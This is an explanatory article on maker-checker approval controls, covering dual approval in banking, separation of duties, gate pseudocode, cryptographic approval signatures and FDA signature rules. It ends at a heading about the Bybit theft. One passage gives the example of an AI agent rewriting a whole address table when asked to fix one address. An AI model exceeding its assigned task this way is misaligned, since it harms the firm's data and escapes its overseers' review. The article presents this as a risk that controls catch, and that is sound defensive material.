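# Maker-checker signatures: separating who proposes a change from who approves it

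## What maker-checker control is and what it guards against

Maker-checker control is a rule that a change takes effect only after someone other than the person who prepared it approves it. The change may be a payment, a new version of a program or an entry in a record. Banks use the rule throughout their payment systems, and software teams follow a similar rule when they ask a colleague to approve a code change before users receive it.

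Suppose a clerk at a building firm has an invoice from a timber supplier for £4,800. She types the supplier's name, account number and amount into the bank's website and presses "submit". The bank's system holds the payment in a queue and notifies a second clerk, who opens it, compares it with the invoice, and approves or rejects it. The bank sends the money only if he approves it. The first clerk cannot approve the payment herself, even if she can approve payments that other people enter.

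The first clerk is the *maker*, the party that prepares a change and submits it for approval. The second is the *checker*, a different party that examines the change and approves or rejects it. The part of the bank's system that holds the payment back is the *gate*, the technical point that blocks a change until the required approvals are present. An *approval* is the checker's recorded decision that the change may go ahead. It becomes an *approval signature* when an electronic or cryptographic mark ties it to a named party and to particular content. A party can be a person, a department, an outside firm or a program.

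The gate turns the rule from an office custom into a control. If the bank would send the money on the first clerk's word alone, the second clerk would review the payment only if the first remembered to ask, and a thief using the first clerk's login would not ask. Kayhan (2024), in *Why Dual Approval Matters*, a note for Citi's business customers, describes a system that enforces the second approval. The customer chooses which types of transaction need a second person, and above what value, and names a pool of checkers. Kayhan recommends at least three approvers for each eligible transaction, so that holidays and sick leave do not stop payments. The value limit is a concession to small staffs, but it lets one person send any payment below it alone.

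### Overlapping names

Several professions arrived at similar rules and named them separately. People often use the names interchangeably, though some of them describe different arrangements.

| Name | Where it is most common | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker-checker | Information systems of banks and other financial firms | One party prepares a transaction and another approves it |
| Dual approval | Online banking for businesses | The same |
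| Four-eyes principle | Finance and management, especially in continental Europe | The same or, more loosely, any decision that needs two people's agreement |
| Dual control | Vaults, keys and cryptographic material | Two people each hold part of the means of access, so that neither can get in alone |
| Two-person rule | Nuclear weapons, hazardous laboratories, aircraft cockpits | Two authorised people are present throughout |
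| Separation of duties | Accounting, auditing, IT security | No one party holds every power needed to complete a sensitive task |
| Two-party review | Software development | Someone other than the author approves a change to code |

Separation of duties is the broadest of these ideas. Accountants commonly divide the work around an asset into authorising its use, keeping custody of it, recording what happens to it, and reconciling the record with other evidence, such as a bank statement. Ideally, nobody does more than one of these. A shop that bars its cashier from keeping the ledger has separated duties, even if nobody approves anyone else's work. Maker-checker control applies the same principle to a single change by separating the power to prepare it from the power to approve it.

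Dual control and the two-person rule also differ from maker-checker control in that they usually require two people to act together. In an American Minuteman missile crew, both officers must turn their launch keys at the same moment, in slots too far apart for one person to reach. Neither officer has drafted anything for the other to examine. Both compare the launch order with a sealed code, but only to confirm that the order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. A checker in an accounts office has the broader job of deciding whether the payment itself is right.

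The US Air Force's version requires each of the two people to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A second clerk who has never seen an invoice can still give the required approval, but is of very little use as a check.

Software teams usually call maker-checker control "two-party review", the term used in SLSA, a public framework for securing how software is produced. The author of a change is the maker, and the reviewer is the checker.

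### Four dangers

Kayhan gives business customers four reasons to turn on dual approval: payment scams, stolen credentials, processing errors and fraud by employees. A scam that deceives an honest clerk and a typing slip both count as honest error, because in each case the maker believes a wrong payment is right. Kayhan's list omits another danger, an automated process that acts outside its instructions.

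A checker can catch the maker's honest mistakes because he reads the figures fresh, while she tends to see what she meant to type. Kayhan mentions wrong account numbers, wrong amounts and breaches of internal procedure. Scams are harder to catch. Suppose a fraudster poses as the timber supplier and sends the maker "new bank details". The checker may find the request odd and phone the supplier on the number already in the firm's files. But if he only compares the payment with the forged letter, the two will match. His check adds protection only to the extent that he uses other evidence or suspects something the maker didn't.

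Maker-checker control makes insider fraud harder because a dishonest maker must either recruit the checker or deceive him, and both risk exposure. Kayhan counts deterrence and the chance of early detection as separate benefits. The control can still fail if the two employees conspire, or if the checker approves whatever a trusted colleague sends.

A thief who has the maker's password can prepare a payment but cannot release it, because release requires a second person's login. This requirement holds the payment even before anyone reviews it. Kayhan also describes the approver verifying the request on an independent device. The protection is still incomplete, because the thief's payment arrives in the checker's queue under a colleague's name and looks routine. If the checker approves it without careful review, the theft succeeds.

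Maker-checker control guards against **an automated process acting outside its instructions**. The process can only propose a change, which waits until a second party has compared it with what the process was supposed to do. For example, a script might submit the same batch of payments twice, or an AI agent (a system that can itself edit files, run commands or submit changes) might rewrite the whole address table when asked to correct one customer's address. Neither case requires bad intent. But software can prepare changes much faster than a person can read them, and a checker with four hundred items waiting is under pressure to approve them in bulk.

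The same approval step guards against four dangers, but each requires something different. Catching errors requires a checker who pays attention and knows something about the work. Guarding against insider fraud requires a checker with no share in the proceeds. Guarding against a stolen account requires two logins that are really separate, and checking an automated process requires a clear statement of what the process was meant to do. A firm can meet one of these requirements and not another, so an auditor learns rather little from being told only that "we have dual approval".

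### Before the change or after it

Auditors divide controls into preventive ones, which stop an unwanted change before it takes effect, and detective ones, which find it afterwards. The gate makes maker-checker control preventive. Kayhan argues that it helps against scams because the second person can catch the attempt before the money has left the account. When the building firm compares its ledger with its bank statement at the end of the month, it is using a detective control. It may discover the false payment to the "timber supplier", but by then the firm may be unable to get the money back.

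The timing of a review determines whether it is a preventive or a detective control. A programmer who examines a colleague's change before release is part of a preventive control. If she examines it the next morning, when the change is already running, her review is a detective control, however carefully she reads.

Which kind suits a task depends largely on whether someone can undo the change. A wrong address in a customer record does limited harm if the system keeps the old value and someone reviews the log each week. A large transfer to a stranger, or the deletion of the only copy of a file, is a much better candidate for a gate. Gates delay good changes as well as bad ones, and people who find the delay intolerable look for ways round it. Most organisations therefore hold a few kinds of change at a gate and let the rest through for later inspection, as Citi's customers do when they set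 a value limit.

### From internal check to separation of privilege

The bookkeeping ancestor of maker-checker control is *internal check*, which divides office work so that one clerk's entries test another's. *Internal Check, Internal Audit And Internal Control*, a set of undated course notes, gives a simple example. The cashier enters a receipt in the cash book, another clerk copies the entry to the ledger, and a third sends the customer a statement of account. A false figure has to get past all three, which according to the notes can happen if the clerks collude. No one in this chain approves anything. The protection comes from requiring the records to agree, so it works mainly by exposing wrong entries after they are made.

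*Factory Accounts*, by Garcke and Fells, first published in 1887, describes a purchasing procedure that resembles maker-checker control, with paper forms in place of software. Materials are requisitioned, the purchase is approved, and then the order goes to the vendor. Garcke and Fells wrote for manufacturers whose workforces had grown too large for the owner to supervise personally. They argued that a proper wages system minimises error and prevents fraud, and they mentioned "dummy men", names on a pay sheet with no workers behind them. They admitted that supervision and record-keeping appear to make production more expensive, but thought the expense insignificant beside the gains from dividing labour in a large works.

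Dicksee (1909), in *Auditing*, the American edition of an English manual of 1892, says an audit should detect fraud, technical errors and errors of principle. Fraud overlaps with the other two because a thief can conceal it only by committing one of those errors. An outside auditor could not scrutinise every item in a sizeable business, and Dicksee thought it highly desirable that the staff have the means to do so themselves. He described the continuous part of an audit as work that the client's own employees often did "under a good system of internal check".

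He also reported that extensive frauds had escaped notice because an auditor verified the balances in a ledger one day and their addition the next, and someone altered the figures in between. He advised auditors to finish each item quickly and to put a special tick against any corrected figure, without telling the bookkeeper what the tick meant. An electronic approval has the same weakness if anyone can edit the payment after the checker has seen it.

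During the twentieth century, internal check became part of a larger idea, internal control. Hay (1993), in *Internal control*, traces this change through statements by professional accounting bodies. In 1936 the American Institute of Accountants defined "internal check and control" as the measures a company takes to safeguard its cash and other assets and to check the clerical side of its bookkeeping. In 1949 it widened the definition to include efficiency and compliance with management policy. In 1958, after critics had warned that the wording could increase auditors' legal liability, it narrowed the part for which auditors were primarily responsible. Interest in internal control grew because auditors had come to rely on their clients' controls, since testing every transaction, Hay reports, had become too expensive. The SEC, the US securities regulator, required auditors to consider the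 adequacy of "the system of internal check and control" when deciding how much to examine.

Computer security has a similar principle, called *separation of privilege*. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists it among its design principles for protecting stored information. It holds that, where feasible, a mechanism that needs two keys is more robust and flexible than one that needs only one. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later commentary, illustrates this with a drawer of launch codes secured by two padlocks. If a different person holds each key, one lost key or one dishonest holder is not enough to open the drawer.

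Two of their other principles describe what a good gate does. Under *fail-safe defaults*, a system grants access only on a positive permission, so a payment nobody has reviewed does not go through. Under *complete mediation*, the system checks every access for authority, so neither administrators nor urgent cases can bypass the check. Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed the detective alternative, which they called *compromise recording*. They suggested that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace a more elaborate mechanism for preventing loss. Their glossary also includes a term that describes the checker's role rather well, though it did not catch on. A *prescript* is a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which creates an opportunity for human judgment and so discourages abuse.

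Separation of privilege, however, only requires two keys, so a clerk who holds both can open the drawer alone. In a computer, the equivalent of the key-holder is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a *principal*, the entity to which the system grants authorisations. They note that several people may use the same principal. One person may also control two principals, and a check that compares only account names will accept that person's second account as a different party.

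## How a system keeps the maker from approving

To stop a maker from approving her own change, a system has to record who prepared the change and check that record whenever someone tries to approve it. Suppose the building firm's timber supplier writes that it has changed banks. Ruth, a clerk at the firm, opens the supplier's record and replaces the account number ending 4471 with one ending 9026. Her colleague Daniel must approve the change before the firm pays anything into the new account. If the letter is a forgery and Daniel approves the change anyway, every later payment meant for the supplier goes to the thief, even if the clerks check the amounts carefully.

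### The life of a change

The system stores Ruth's proposed number separately from the live supplier record and gives the proposal a *state*, a label that determines what people can do with it next. The proposal starts as a draft, then waits for a checker once Ruth submits it. Even after approval, the old number stays in the live record until the system applies the change.

| From | To | Condition |
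|---|---|---|
| Draft | Submitted | Someone with the right to prepare supplier changes submits it with every required field complete |
| Submitted | Approved | Enough people with the right to approve, none of whom prepared or edited the change, approve its current version before the deadline |
| Submitted | Rejected | One person who meets the same conditions refuses it |
| Submitted or approved | Submitted | Someone edits it, and the system deletes any approvals |
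| Approved | Applied | The deadline has not passed, and the live record still holds the old number that the checker saw |
| Submitted or approved | Expired | The deadline passes |

Rejected, applied and expired are final states. If Ruth wants to try again after a rejection, she starts a new draft.

In the pseudocode below, `login` is the account in use, `person(login)` is the person who holds it, and `require` stops the routine if its condition is false.

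```
submit(change, login):
    require change.state is DRAFT and change is complete
    require may_prepare(login)
    add person(login) to change.makers
    change.old_value = live value
    change.deadline  = now + 5 days
    change.state     = SUBMITTED

edit(change, login, new_value):
    require change.state in {DRAFT, SUBMITTED, APPROVED}
    require may_prepare(login)
    change.new_value = new_value
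    change.version   = change.version + 1
    add person(login) to change.makers
    clear change.approvers
    if change.state is APPROVED: change.state = SUBMITTED

approve(change, login, version_seen):
    require change.state is SUBMITTED and now < change.deadline
    require may_approve(login)
    require person(login) not in change.makers
    require version_seen = change.version
    add person(login) to change.approvers
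    if size(change.approvers) >= approvals_needed(change):
        change.state = APPROVED

apply(change):
    require change.state is APPROVED and now < change.deadline
    require live value = change.old_value
    live value   = change.new_value
    change.state = APPLIED
```

Ruth prepared the change, so she fails the test `person(login) not in change.makers`, even if she has the right to approve other people's changes. The code keeps a set of makers because several people may edit one change. Suppose Daniel phones the supplier and learns that the number ends in 9062, not 9026. If he corrects the digits himself, he becomes one of the makers, and a third person, such as their supervisor Moira, must approve the result. Otherwise only Daniel would have seen the final number. If no third person is available, he should reject the change and let Ruth prepare it again.

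The version test prevents Daniel from approving digits he has never seen, which could otherwise happen if Ruth edited the change while he still had the old version on his screen. A stronger method ties the approval to the content itself. A real system must also run each routine as one indivisible step, so that no edit can happen between the last test and the writing of the new number.

A `reject` routine runs the same checks as `approve`, and a timer expires changes that have passed their deadline. Expiry prevents a forgotten approval from taking effect months later, when the supplier may have changed banks again.

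### Static and dynamic separation

Much of the theory behind these tests goes back to Clark and Wilson's 1987 paper, *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. Nash and Poland's 1990 conference paper, *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty*, identifies the earlier paper's two main defences against fraud and error as the *well-formed transaction*, which lets people alter data only through approved procedures, and separation of duty. A computer cannot normally tell whether a stored account number belongs to the timber supplier. Clark and Wilson proposed giving each step of the work to a different person and relying on agreement between those people in place of the check the computer cannot make.

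Their enforcement rule requires the system to keep a list of permitted combinations of user, procedure and data. But they also wrote that each user must have access to only certain programs, which suggests fixed job boundaries. Later writers distinguished two ways of separating duties.

Under **static separation**, no person may hold both roles. If M is the set of people who may prepare supplier changes and C is the set who may approve them, the two sets have no member in common:

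M ∩ C = ∅

Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001) gave a more general form of the rule in a proposed standard for *role-based access control*, in which administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. Their rule takes a set of roles and a number n, at least 2, and forbids anyone from holding n or more roles from the set. For example, a firm could bar anyone from holding three or more of its four purchasing roles. With two roles and n = 2, the rule reduces to the formula above. Where senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones, the test must also count inherited roles, or a promotion could give a supervisor permissions that the rule is meant to separate.

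Under **dynamic separation**, a person may hold both roles but may not use both on one item. Let P(x) be the people who prepared or edited a change x, and A(x) the people who approved it. Then, for every change x:

P(x) ∩ A(x) = ∅

The pseudocode enforces this second formula. Static separation, though it looks stricter, guarantees the dynamic rule only as long as nobody changes roles. If Ruth submits the new account number on Monday and moves to the approvers' role on Tuesday, she can approve her own change on Wednesday without ever having held both roles at once. A firm that relies on static separation therefore still needs to check, for each change, that the approver is not the person who submitted it.

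Nash and Poland argued that static separation does not match the way offices work. In their example, clerks enter invoices, purchasing officers verify them and supervisors authorise payment. An officer with spare time will help enter a backlog, and a supervisor may verify an especially complicated invoice, but no officer verifies an invoice he entered. Role permissions cannot enforce this restriction, because a system that checks only roles lets an officer who may both enter and verify invoices do both to the same one. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, also judged static separation too rigid for real organisations.

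In an office of three under static separation, if Ruth and Moira are makers and Daniel is the only checker, no change can be approved while Daniel is away. Under dynamic separation, any two of the three can complete a change, including a fraudulent one. Static separation would prevent Ruth and Moira from completing a fraud without Daniel.

The term "dynamic separation" can mislead, because Ferraiolo and colleagues use it for a rule about which roles a person can have active at the same time. In their example, someone who is both a cashier and a cashier supervisor must close the cash drawer and drop the cashier role before acting as supervisor. That rule alone would let Ruth submit a change as a maker, switch roles and approve it as a checker. Anyone buying software that advertises dynamic separation should ask whether it checks that different people submitted and approved each item.

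Nash and Poland's own version, *object-based separation*, bars anyone who has performed one transaction on an item from performing another on it. Their low-overhead way to enforce this is to give each item a label with a slot for every type of transaction. Each slot holds either "not permitted", "not yet executed" or the ID of the user who performed that transaction. A user may proceed only if she is authorized to perform the transaction, the item permits it and her ID appears in no other slot. If someone alters the data, the system resets the affected slots and people must repeat those transactions.

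Simon and Zurko pointed out that people sometimes have good reason to act twice on one item, as Ruth does when she corrects a change she has already submitted. Their *history-based separation* only forbids one person from performing every action in a task on the same item. In a three-step task, one person could still perform two of the steps, so the firm must also forbid anyone from both preparing and approving the same change.

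Nash and Poland also considered the lunch hour, when the only person available to approve a change may be the one who prepared it. They warned that if the rules simply block her, staff will break them, for example by "borrowing" passwords. Their solution lets a second authorised person repeat the original step and take over responsibility for it, like crossing out someone's signature on a form and signing instead. Daniel could replace Moira as maker of the supplier change, and she could then approve it. The pseudocode forbids this because it never removes anyone from the set of makers. This is less convenient but safer, because Daniel might re-sign without checking the change, and Moira would in effect be approving her own work.

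### Several approvals, thresholds and stand-ins

Some changes deserve more than one checker. Under *k-of-n approval*, any k of n authorised people must approve. The pseudocode stores approvers as a set, so a person who approves twice still counts once. Since the maker can't be one of the k approvers, a fraud needs k + 1 willing people. If the maker belongs to the group of n, only n − 1 people remain to approve her change, so under a two-of-three rule both of the others must be at work.

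The firm also has to decide what a rejection does. In the pseudocode, one rejection ends the change. If a rejection just didn't count as an approval, Ruth could keep asking people until k of them approved.

A *value threshold* makes the number of approvals depend on the amount. A firm might require one checker up to £10,000 and two above it. A clerk could avoid the second checker by splitting a £15,000 payment into two of £7,500, so the system should add up recent payments to the same payee. A change to a supplier's account number has no amount, so software that treats a missing amount as zero would require the fewest approvals, although the change can redirect a year's payments. The firm should require the most approvals for such changes, or base the number on what it usually pays that supplier.

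When Daniel goes on holiday, he may *delegate* his right to approve to Ruth. The test on each item still stops her from approving her own changes, provided the system records her as the approver and not Daniel. The right should lapse on a fixed date, and she should not be able to pass it on. If Daniel prepares a change and Ruth approves it with the authority he lent her, the maker has chosen his own checker. A careful system therefore compares the makers with both the person who approves and the person who delegated the right.

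### Official requirements and emergency override

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies must follow it, and many companies adopt it. Three of its entries directly concern maker-checker control, and NIST's list of changes for the current release, 5.2.0 (August 2025), includes none of them.

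AC-5, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it needs to keep apart, and to define access rights that support the separation. It does not itself require a second approval. The fuller discussion in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* advises organisations to look across all their systems. Ruth might be unable to approve a change in the accounts program but still able to edit the same supplier record through another.

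AC-3(2) requires dual authorisation for the commands or actions the organisation selects. Two authorised people must approve before the action goes ahead, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion. It is unclear from the wording whether the requester may count as one of the two. CM-5(4), which Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces, requires dual authorisation for changes to selected system components and system-level information. A change to the supplier's account number fits more naturally under AC-3(2), and a change to the gate's settings under CM-5(4).

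Both entries leave blanks for the organisation to fill in. A firm that omits supplier bank details from its AC-3(2) list can meet the control as written and still let one clerk change them.

NIST also recognises that waiting for a second person can be dangerous where public safety requires an immediate response. Another entry, AC-3(10), provides for an *audited override*, in which people in designated roles may bypass an access control under conditions the organisation has defined, and the system records what they do. Its examples of such conditions are a threat to human life and an event that threatens the organisation's critical work. If the organisation creates temporary accounts for a crisis, the system should disable or remove them automatically after a set period.

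Someone other than the person who used an override must review it later. The system can enforce this by marking the change "applied without approval" until the reviewer signs it off, but the change has already taken effect, so the review can only detect a bad change, not prevent it. A supplier's new account number rarely justifies an override. A fraudster may insist that the change is urgent, but the firm can hold the payment while Daniel phones the supplier.

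### Two implementations in banking

Oracle's *Maker – Checker*, a page in the documentation for its bank payments software, says that another user "with the requisite rights" must authorise every operation. This matches the pseudocode's two tests, that the approver is someone other than the maker and is allowed to approve this kind of change. The page's wording doesn't specify whether "another user" means another person or only another account.

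Nash and Poland describe the Racal-Guardata RGL250, a sealed, hand-held device for authenticating payment instructions. Several thousand were in use in 1990. A clerk typed in an instruction, then two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, checked it on the device's screen and approved it in either order. Once both had approved, the device produced an eight-digit code that the recipient could use to confirm where the instruction came from and that nobody had altered it.

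Two officers from the Green team could not release an instruction on their own. Each day the managers activated one or two officers from each team, which made it harder for a dishonest pair to plan ahead. The clerk did not log in, because the banks held the officers responsible for the accuracy of what the clerk typed. An officer could therefore type an instruction and approve it for his team, but an officer from the other team still had to agree.

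The manufacturer suggested that in a small branch a manager could also act as an authorising officer, using a separate identity on the device for each role. Nash and Poland inferred that some security authorities had accepted this because, with adequate outside controls, nobody in so small a branch could hide misuse.

### Where the rule breaks

One person can also end up with two accounts by accident. If Ruth moves to another department and receives a new login but keeps the old one, comparing account names no longer stops her from approving her own changes. Simon and Zurko recommended grouping all the accounts that belong to one user, so that the system separates duties between people. The `person(login)` function in the pseudocode does this, but only if someone keeps the list of accounts and owners up to date. Ferraiolo and colleagues defined a user as a human being, but noted that the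 concept could extend to machines and autonomous agents. If Ruth controls a script with its own login, the list also has to link that login to her.

Even an accurate list can't keep the maker from approving if people share passwords. If Daniel gives Ruth his password before going on holiday, she can submit the new account number as herself and approve it as him, and the record will show two people. NIST requires organisations to identify each user uniquely and, where people share an account, to authenticate each person individually before granting access to it. Requiring a physical token as well as a password makes lending more awkward, though Daniel can still leave the token for Ruth. A proper delegation procedure removes the usual reason for lending either.

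Comparing identities doesn't help if Ruth and Daniel agree to share the proceeds. According to Simon and Zurko, Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the people for each operation at random, so that conspirators could not count on working together. If a firm has five eligible checkers and only Daniel is dishonest, Ruth's false change has a one-in-five chance of reaching him. But if she can withdraw and resubmit the change, she can keep trying until it reaches him, so the system should keep the first assignment. Random choice gives much less protection in an office of three.

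An administrator with write access to the database can bypass approval alone by replacing the live account number directly, without creating a change for anyone to approve. The administrator could also alter the recorded maker, set up a second account of their own with approval rights, set the required number of approvals to zero, or briefly turn off the approval check. Clark and Wilson held that a person who can certify a procedure must not run it. But Simon and Zurko observed that Clark and Wilson's model did not include the certifier's identity, so the security administrator had to remember the restriction and enforce it by hand.

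The firm can put role assignments and the gate's settings under maker-checker control, and give write access to supplier records only to the program that applies approved changes. It can also protect the log by following another entry in the catalogue, AU-9(5), which requires two people to authorise moving or deleting selected audit records. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* reproduces an older wording of this entry. The RGL250 had a physical defence that ordinary software lacks. If anyone opened the case, the device erased its memory, including the cryptographic keys it needed to produce codes.

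In most firms, an administrator still has enough control over the machines to bypass these measures and change a supplier's account number without approval. The firm can detect this by comparing each supplier's live account number every night with the last approved change and reporting any mismatch. The comparison should use a copy of the approval log that the administrator cannot edit, and the report should go to someone other than the administrator.

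## What an approval signature binds

In the supplier example, the system ties Daniel's approval to a version number. If an administrator edits the proposed account number directly in the database without changing the version number, the approval stays attached to an account number Daniel never saw. An approval signature fixes this only if it depends on the account number itself, which many so-called signatures don't.

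### Three kinds of signature

A *handwritten or typed mark* is a name or initials on a document. An *authenticated click* is an entry a system writes in its own records when a logged-in user presses "approve". A *cryptographic signature* is a number a device calculates from the content and a *private key*, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. Anyone can check the signature with the signer's *public key*, a matching number the signer can share freely.

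| | Who approved | What they approved | When | With what meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten or typed mark | Someone who wrote like Daniel, or merely typed his name | The page that carries the mark, if nobody has altered it | The date the signer wrote | Any wording beside the mark |
| Authenticated click | Someone using Daniel's login, if the system's records are honest | The record the click refers to, which may have changed since | The time on the system's clock | The label on the button, or the role the system recorded |
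| Cryptographic signature | Someone able to use Daniel's private key | The exact content signed | The time the signer's device supplied, unless an outside service confirms it | Whatever the signed text states |

An auditor who relies on an approval click has to trust whoever runs the system, because an administrator can add a click that Daniel never made. The administrator can't produce Daniel's cryptographic signature without his private key, but the signature doesn't prove that Daniel read the change or that the account belongs to the timber supplier.

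The law also accepts weaker marks. 21 CFR Part 11, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), contains the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for signatures on the electronic records the agency requires. It defines an *electronic signature* as any symbol or series of symbols that a person adopts as the legally binding equivalent of a handwritten signature. A *digital signature* is a narrower, cryptographic kind that lets others verify the signer's identity and the integrity of the data. A typed name can therefore bind Daniel legally even if it gives no way to detect later changes to the record.

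European law has an intermediate category, the "advanced" electronic signature. According to GMP-Verlag's *What are the requirements for advanced electronic signatures?*, it must identify the signer and be uniquely linked to that person. The signer must also be able to keep sole control of the data used to sign, and any later change to the signed content must be detectable. Cryptographic signatures are the usual way to meet the last requirement.

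### From digest to gate

A *digest*, also called a hash, is a short value computed from a file or record that changes if the content changes. A cryptographic approval of Ruth's change takes four steps:

1. Daniel's device writes out the change in a fixed form, with a label on every field: the change's own reference number, the supplier, the old account number and the new one. Without labels, supplier 12 with an amount of 345 would look the same as supplier 123 with an amount of 45.
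2. The device computes the digest of that text.
3. It adds the context (the decision "approve", Daniel's name and role, the time, an expiry date and the name of the system) and signs the digest and context together with his private key.
4. Just before applying the change, the gate computes the digest again from the content it is about to apply. It compares this with the digest Daniel signed and tests his signature with his public key. It then checks that he may approve such changes and is not one of the makers.

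The context stops people from reusing a genuine signature for another purpose. If the signed text left out the decision, someone could present Daniel's signature on a rejection as an approval. If it left out the system's name, an approval he gave in a training copy of the software would also work in the live one. The reference number and expiry date stop a thief from resubmitting an old approval.

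Very small numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the device computes its digest from the last four digits of the account number alone. It multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adds the results and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. For 9026 this gives:

9×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 6×4 = 39, remainder 6

Daniel's private key is 7 and his public key is 3. To sign, his device raises the digest, 6, to the power 7 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. 6⁷ is 279,936, which leaves a remainder of 30, so his signature is 30. The gate raises 30 to the power 3, gets 27,000, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 6. This matches the digest of 9026, so the signature is valid.

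Now suppose an administrator changes the last digit, making the number 9028. The gate computes a new digest:

9×1 + 0×2 + 2×3 + 8×4 = 47, remainder 14

Daniel's signature still gives 6, so the gate refuses the change. A valid signature for 14 would be 20, and calculating it requires the private key.

The example simplifies RSA, a widely used signature method, so much that anyone could break it. The number 6000 also has the digest 6, so Daniel's signature would pass for that account too. Anyone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private key from the public one. In real systems, RSA commonly replaces 33 with a number more than 600 digits long, and SHA-256, a standard digest method, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results. No practical method is known for finding two texts with the same SHA-256 digest. A tiny edit changes the whole digest. For example, the digest of the single character "1" begins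 6b86b273, and that of "2" begins d4735e3a.

The time is the least reliable part of the signed text, because Daniel can reset the clock on his device. An outside time-stamping service can fix this by signing the digest together with the time from its own clock. The service doesn't need to see the change.

### Signatures from several people

A k-of-n rule can use ordinary signatures. The gate collects them and applies the change once k different people have signed the same digest. As with logins, it must count people rather than keys. If the rule requires two approvals, and Daniel signs the version ending 9026 while Moira signs a corrected version ending 9062, each version has only one approval and the gate applies neither.

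The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of losing keys. Under a three-of-six rule, a thief needs three people's keys, and the firm can lose three keys and still approve changes. Raising k to five makes theft harder, but then losing two keys stops all approvals.

Another method, the *threshold signature*, divides one private key into n shares, any k of which can produce a single signature. Suppose the firm wants any two of its three staff to be able to use the private key 7. It draws the line y = 7 + 4x and gives Ruth the point (1, 11), Daniel the point (2, 15) and Moira the point (3, 19). Any two points determine the line, which meets the vertical axis at 7. A single point lies on many lines, so one person's share doesn't reveal the key. For a larger k, the firm would use a curve that takes k points to determine. Practical schemes do this arithmetic with remainders,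 as in the signature example, and each person computes part of the signature so that nobody assembles the whole key.

Threshold signatures are compact, but they usually don't record which k people took part. This is a serious drawback in maker-checker control because the gate can't use the signature to check whether the maker was one of them. Separate signatures are better for approvals.

### Why a signed commit is not an approval

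Software teams already sign much of their work. Most use Git to track versions of their code, and Git records each change to the files as a *commit*. A developer can sign a commit with a private key. The signature covers the digest of the files, the link to the previous commit, the author's name and the message describing the change.

A valid signature on a commit proves that someone with the signing key made the commit. The author's name is only text that the developer's software filled in, so the team has to know whose key it is. Even then, the signature identifies only the maker. A developer who signs her own harmful change produces a valid signature, which doesn't show that anyone else has looked at the code.

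Reviewers usually approve code by logging in to the website that hosts it and clicking a button, and the record stays in that site's database. To approve cryptographically, a reviewer would sign a separate statement containing the commit's digest and the decision. Any later commit has a different digest and needs a new statement, which fits SLSA's rule that the final revision must be the one approved.

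### Records of drug manufacturing

US rules for finished drugs, in 21 CFR Part 211 (eCFR, 1978), require two signatures on each product's master production record, which sets out its ingredients, quantities and manufacturing instructions. One person must prepare, date and sign the record, and a second must check it independently, then date and sign it too.

On the factory floor, a second person examines each container of weighed ingredient to confirm that the quality control unit released it, that the weight matches the batch record and that the container is properly identified. One person adds each ingredient to the batch and another verifies it. A second person also verifies the calculated yield and reviews the original laboratory records. The quality control unit must review and approve all of a batch's production records before the firm releases the batch.

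Part 211 lets automated equipment replace one of the two people in some of these tasks. If a machine weighs an ingredient, adds it to the batch or calculates the yield, one person can check that it did so properly. The master production record and the review of laboratory records still need two people.

Part 211 determines where a signature is necessary, and Part 11 sets the conditions an electronic one must meet. Part 211 asks for a full handwritten signature from the person who prepares the master record, but an electronic signature that complies with Part 11 generally counts as equivalent. The signed record must display three things, both on screen and in print:

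- the signer's printed name
- the date and time of signing
- the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship

The stated meaning of each signature distinguishes the maker from the checker. Two names at the foot of a master record are poor evidence of an independent check if a reader can't tell who wrote the record and who examined it.

Part 11 also requires a link between signature and record, so that nobody can cut out, copy or transfer a signature to falsify a record "by ordinary means". The link need not be cryptographic. In a *closed system*, where the people responsible for the records also control access, a firm may use authenticated clicks and protect the link with access controls. An *open system*, where others control access, needs further measures as circumstances require, such as encryption and digital signatures. An approval that complies with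 Part 11 may therefore depend heavily on the honesty of the firm's administrators.

The regulation addresses that risk through the signer's credentials. Signatures that don't use biometrics need at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. After the first signature in a continuous session, the signer can use just one component. This saves time when signing forty entries, but someone at Daniel's unlocked terminal may need only his password. Firms must also ensure that using another person's signature takes at least two people working together. A system fails this requirement if one administrator can reset Daniel's password and sign as him.

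The eCFR text, current to August 2026, lists no amendment to Part 11 since March 2023. The FDA has issued newer, nonbinding guidance on testing the software, though for makers of medical devices, not drugs. *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a version from September 2025, recommends matching the amount of testing to the risk. In one example, a system for handling faulty products has an electronic signature function that requires a login and password and records the signer's name and role with the date and time. The manufacturer decides that a failure would not foreseeably compromise safety, so it has users try the function in realistic scenarios instead of following a detailed test script. That decision would be harder to defend if the signature were the only safeguard against releasing a dangerous batch.

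In July 2025, PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, released a draft revision of Annex 11, its rules for computerised systems, for consultation. The draft would link signatures more strictly to content by requiring firms either to prevent changes to a signed record or to ensure that a changed record clearly appears as unsigned. This would prevent a *stale approval*, an approval of a change that someone has since altered.

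The draft also covers ink signatures on paper for records that remain in a computer. It suggests printing the record's digest on the page that the person signs. If someone later edits the record, its digest will no longer match the printed one. An ink signature can therefore bind exact content almost as well as one made with a private key, provided someone compares the digests. The European Medicines Agency's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final Annex 11 text for delivery to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026.

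### What the signer sees: the Bybit theft

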